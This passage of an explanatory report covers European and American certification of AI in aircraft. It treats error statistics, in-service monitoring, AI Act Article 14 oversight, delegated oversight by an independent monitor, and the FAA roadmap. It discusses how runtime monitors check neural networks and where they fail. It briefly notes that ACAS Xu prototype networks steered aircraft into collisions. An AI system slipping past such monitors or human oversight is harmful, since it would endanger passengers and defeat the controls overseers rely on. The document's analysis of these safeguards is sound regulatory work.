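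EASA warns that the result is an average, and an average can hide a dangerous condition. An error rate of 0.08 per cent could mean 0.01 per cent in clear air and 1 per cent in haze, if haze appears in 7 per cent of the images. EASA recommends finding the parts of the ODD where errors are concentrated and then changing the design or restricting its use. A monitor that reliably detected haze could switch to another landing aid, but the network would then be used for only the 93 per cent of images taken in clear air.

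EASA also says that linking these probabilities to a safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. An error in one image in 12,500 is far from one failure in a billion hours, and converting errors per image into failures per hour requires knowing how long an error lasts and whether anything else catches it.

When two parts are supposed to be independent, EASA suggests checking that their errors are uncorrelated. If a network and a conventional vision program are each wrong on one image in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, a million images should contain about one on which both are wrong. If the test finds 100 such images, the program is missing 10 per cent of the network's errors instead of the expected 0.1 per cent.

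This is a practical way to find a shared weakness, because it needs only a large collection of images rather than billions of flight hours. A good result is less informative, because two programs that both fail when ice covers the camera will seem independent if none of the test images show ice.

#### Evidence after approval

EASA expects the developer to keep assessing the AI in service. The aircraft must record enough data to show when the AI behaved unexpectedly and what its inputs and outputs were at the time. Before approval, the developer must decide what to measure, what limits to set and how often to check the measurements against them.

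For a system with a monitor, these records could include every takeover, whether or not it was needed. Suppose the safety case assumes one unsafe command in 10,000 flight hours, as in the earlier common-cause example. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, should produce about 30 unsafe commands a year. If the monitors intervene 300 times that year and investigators find that most of the commands were unsafe, the assumption was wrong by nearly a factor of ten, and the developer can act before a monitor misses one. The records are less likely to reveal a dangerous command that the monitor missed, unless something else on the aircraft detected it.

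### The 2025 proposal

EASA formally consults on new rules through a Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA). NPA 2025-07 would turn much of the concept paper into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and gives guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), this first stage creates a general framework, and a second stage is to build that framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

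The second stage matters most to an aircraft manufacturer. According to the plan for the rulemaking task, EASA intends in that stage to amend all the related certification specifications, along with the rules on subjects such as pilot licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes. Until then, the first proposal, even if adopted, would leave open exactly how its requirements apply to a particular type of aircraft.

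Regulatory specialists at the training company CAE, quoted by Halldale, describe the proposed requirements as high-level and independent of technology. Such requirements normally state what a system must achieve and let the applicant choose the design, so runtime assurance would be one possible way to comply but not a required architecture. The monitoring objectives from Issue 02 will probably have counterparts in the new rules, because EASA used the concept paper as its starting point. EASA moved some objectives in the process, and in its November 2025 slides it shifted over-reliance on AI from ethics to human factors. That seems a better place for it, since whether a pilot relies too much on a system depends heavily on the display, the training and the time available.

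The consultation opened in November 2025 and was due to last three months. Unmanned Airspace had reported that a second proposal was planned for 2026, but EASA did not mention one in its conference paper of September 2026, and still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. That month, AVweb described the agency as moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation, which is the task of the second stage. Until EASA completes that work, applicants depend on special conditions and the concept paper.

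### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

The Act affects aircraft mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic law on aviation safety. When the European Commission makes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to those requirements. The phrase "take into account" leaves room to adapt them, so aviation rules could define effective oversight differently from the rules for software that screens job applicants.

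At Levels 1 and 2, a pilot or another user is present and can intervene, though the evidence on pilot confirmation suggests they may not always do so in time. Level 3 is harder to reconcile with Article 14, because a person may be far away or absent. The proposed Issue 03 extends EASA's guidance to Level 3 operations. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from stored knowledge. EASA accepted comments on the draft until 12 August 2026.

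#### Oversight by an independent system

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only after an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces a watchful human. According to the post, EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14.

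Remote oversight depends on alerts, because the operator has no reason to look if the system does not detect a problem. The operator might also need 30 seconds to read an alert, look at the right display and decide what to do. In that time, a drone flying at 25 metres per second travels 750 metres. A monitor on board would still have to deal with any danger closer than that.

Delegated oversight comes closer to letting a certified monitor replace the pilot as the check on an AI. The argument for it is that people would still set the limits in advance and decide when the system may operate, and a program would enforce those limits faster than any person could. Auto GCAS shows that automatic enforcement can be safer than waiting for a human to respond.

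The main legal difficulty is that Article 14 calls for oversight by "natural persons", and a program is not a natural person. If no person can stop the AI or disregard its output during the flight, setting limits beforehand does not seem to provide the powers that Article 14 lists. EASA could reply that Article 108 requires aviation rules only to take Article 14 into account, and that Article 14 itself makes oversight depend on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Whether that is enough may depend on how much control a person on the ground keeps.

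Delegating oversight to a machine is also technically difficult. Unlike a conventional monitor, a watchful human might notice smoke over the planned landing site, or a crowd gathering there, even if no written rule mentions either. An oversight system that could do the same would probably need learned components, and therefore the same kind of assurance as the AI it oversees. A system limited to written rules would be easier to certify but would replace only part of what a human overseer does. Delegated oversight is much easier to justify for a drone in closed airspace, where engineers can list most of the dangers, than for an airliner.

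The account is second-hand and the text is a draft, so an applicant cannot rely on either form of oversight yet.

### Credit for making flying safer

Certification assessments normally cover what happens when a system fails and leave out the accidents it prevents. If an AI traffic detector prevented six collisions and caused one by distracting a pilot, the usual assessment would focus on the one it caused, even though there would be five fewer collisions overall.

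According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft would let the assurance level drop by one when an AI clearly makes an operation safer overall. A special EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and the level could not fall below a set minimum.

If EASA keeps its ban on Level B items, a reduction from B to C would make a neural network eligible for some functions whose failure is hazardous, even without an external monitor. The applicant would first have to prove the benefit, which is difficult for a system that has never been in service. It is also unclear whether a developer could combine this reduction with the one for an independent monitor. Doing so could leave a network involved in a hazardous failure with very little assurance of its own.

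The draft proposes "shadow operations", which could supply some of the evidence. The AI would run on aircraft in normal service, and its outputs would be recorded without affecting the flight. In a year, a hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would provide 300,000 hours, about the amount of failure-free operation needed to support the limit for a major failure.

Shadow operation would give realistic evidence for a traffic detector or an adviser, because the aircraft's path depends little on whether the AI is active. But when the network being tested is one that steers, a pilot corrects every small deviation, so the network is never exposed to the consequences of its own commands. This matters because a network can give mostly sensible answers one at a time and still steer aircraft into collisions, as the ACAS Xu prototypes did.

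### The American position

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA plans to begin with lower-risk uses of AI, learn from them, and rely on existing safety requirements and industry standards where it can. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which changes only when somebody installs a new version, from learning AI, which continues to change while it operates. A developer can test learned AI before approval, but evidence about learning AI may be out of date within a day.

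The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and use it. EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming" and has a separate level for systems that share tasks and goals with a pilot. The difference is partly vocabulary, but it could affect how each authority assesses a virtual co-pilot. The natural questions under the FAA's approach are which functions of the missing crew member the equipment performs and what happens when each fails. EASA would ask these too, and would add objectives for how the pilot and the system communicate and keep a shared view of the situation.

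The roadmap does not make runtime assurance an accepted substitute for assuring a neural network. However, the FAA and NASA paid for the air-taxi study by Peterson and colleagues, and an FAA software specialist contributed the example of a learning autopilot to F3269-21. Neither contribution commits the FAA to approving a design.

American rules for small aeroplanes let an applicant use an industry standard, such as F3269, to show compliance if the FAA accepts it for that purpose. The FAA could accept F3269 as a way of designing the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, and these parts could be developed under DO-178C like any other software. The applicant would still need the FAA to agree on the evidence for the network and on how much credit to give the monitor.

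It is unclear whether any civil approval has relied on F3269. Garmin's Autoland is the closest approved example of a recovery function that can complete a flight. However, it takes over from a pilot, and its approval does not show that the FAA would accept it as the backup for a neural network.

### The unfinished industry standard

Both authorities recognise DO-178C for conventional software, so a developer knows in advance which evidence to produce. A joint committee of SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE is writing the counterpart for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. In Issue 02, EASA said it would use the progress of this work to complete its own list of acceptable methods.

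The standard was still a draft when Gabreau and colleagues tried its approach on ACAS Xu in 2022, and the committee was still working on it when EASA published Issue 02 in 2024. It is unclear whether the committee has since issued a final version. Even after publication, each authority would have to recognise the standard and decide which assurance levels it is sufficient for.

A common standard would be particularly useful for the Level C network in a system with a Level A monitor. The developer can already certify the monitor by established methods, but there is no agreed way to show that the network meets Level C, so the applicant has to negotiate the evidence with each authority separately.

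### How the two authorities compare

EASA has published far more detail than the FAA. An applicant in Europe can read the objectives, see which assurance levels are prohibited and plan a monitor accordingly. The FAA's roadmap contains no comparable list and no general ban on Levels A and B, but that does not amount to permission. An American applicant therefore knows less in advance about what the agency will accept.

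| Question | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Are there detailed objectives for neural networks? | Yes, as guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | Not in the roadmap |
| Is there a ceiling on how critical the AI may be? | No Level A or B items for now | None in the roadmap, which favours starting with lower-risk uses |
| Is a monitor with a conventional backup recognised? | Yes, as a way to reduce remaining risk | Not as a general route to approval in the roadmap |
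| Could a monitor replace human oversight? | Under discussion for Level 3 | Not settled by the roadmap |

Manufacturers usually want to sell the same aircraft in both markets. PilotEye's developers, for example, sought approval from both authorities at the same time. A company seeking both approvals for a neural network would have little reason to design a Level B version for the United States that EASA would refuse. EASA's ceiling may therefore limit American designs too while it remains in place.
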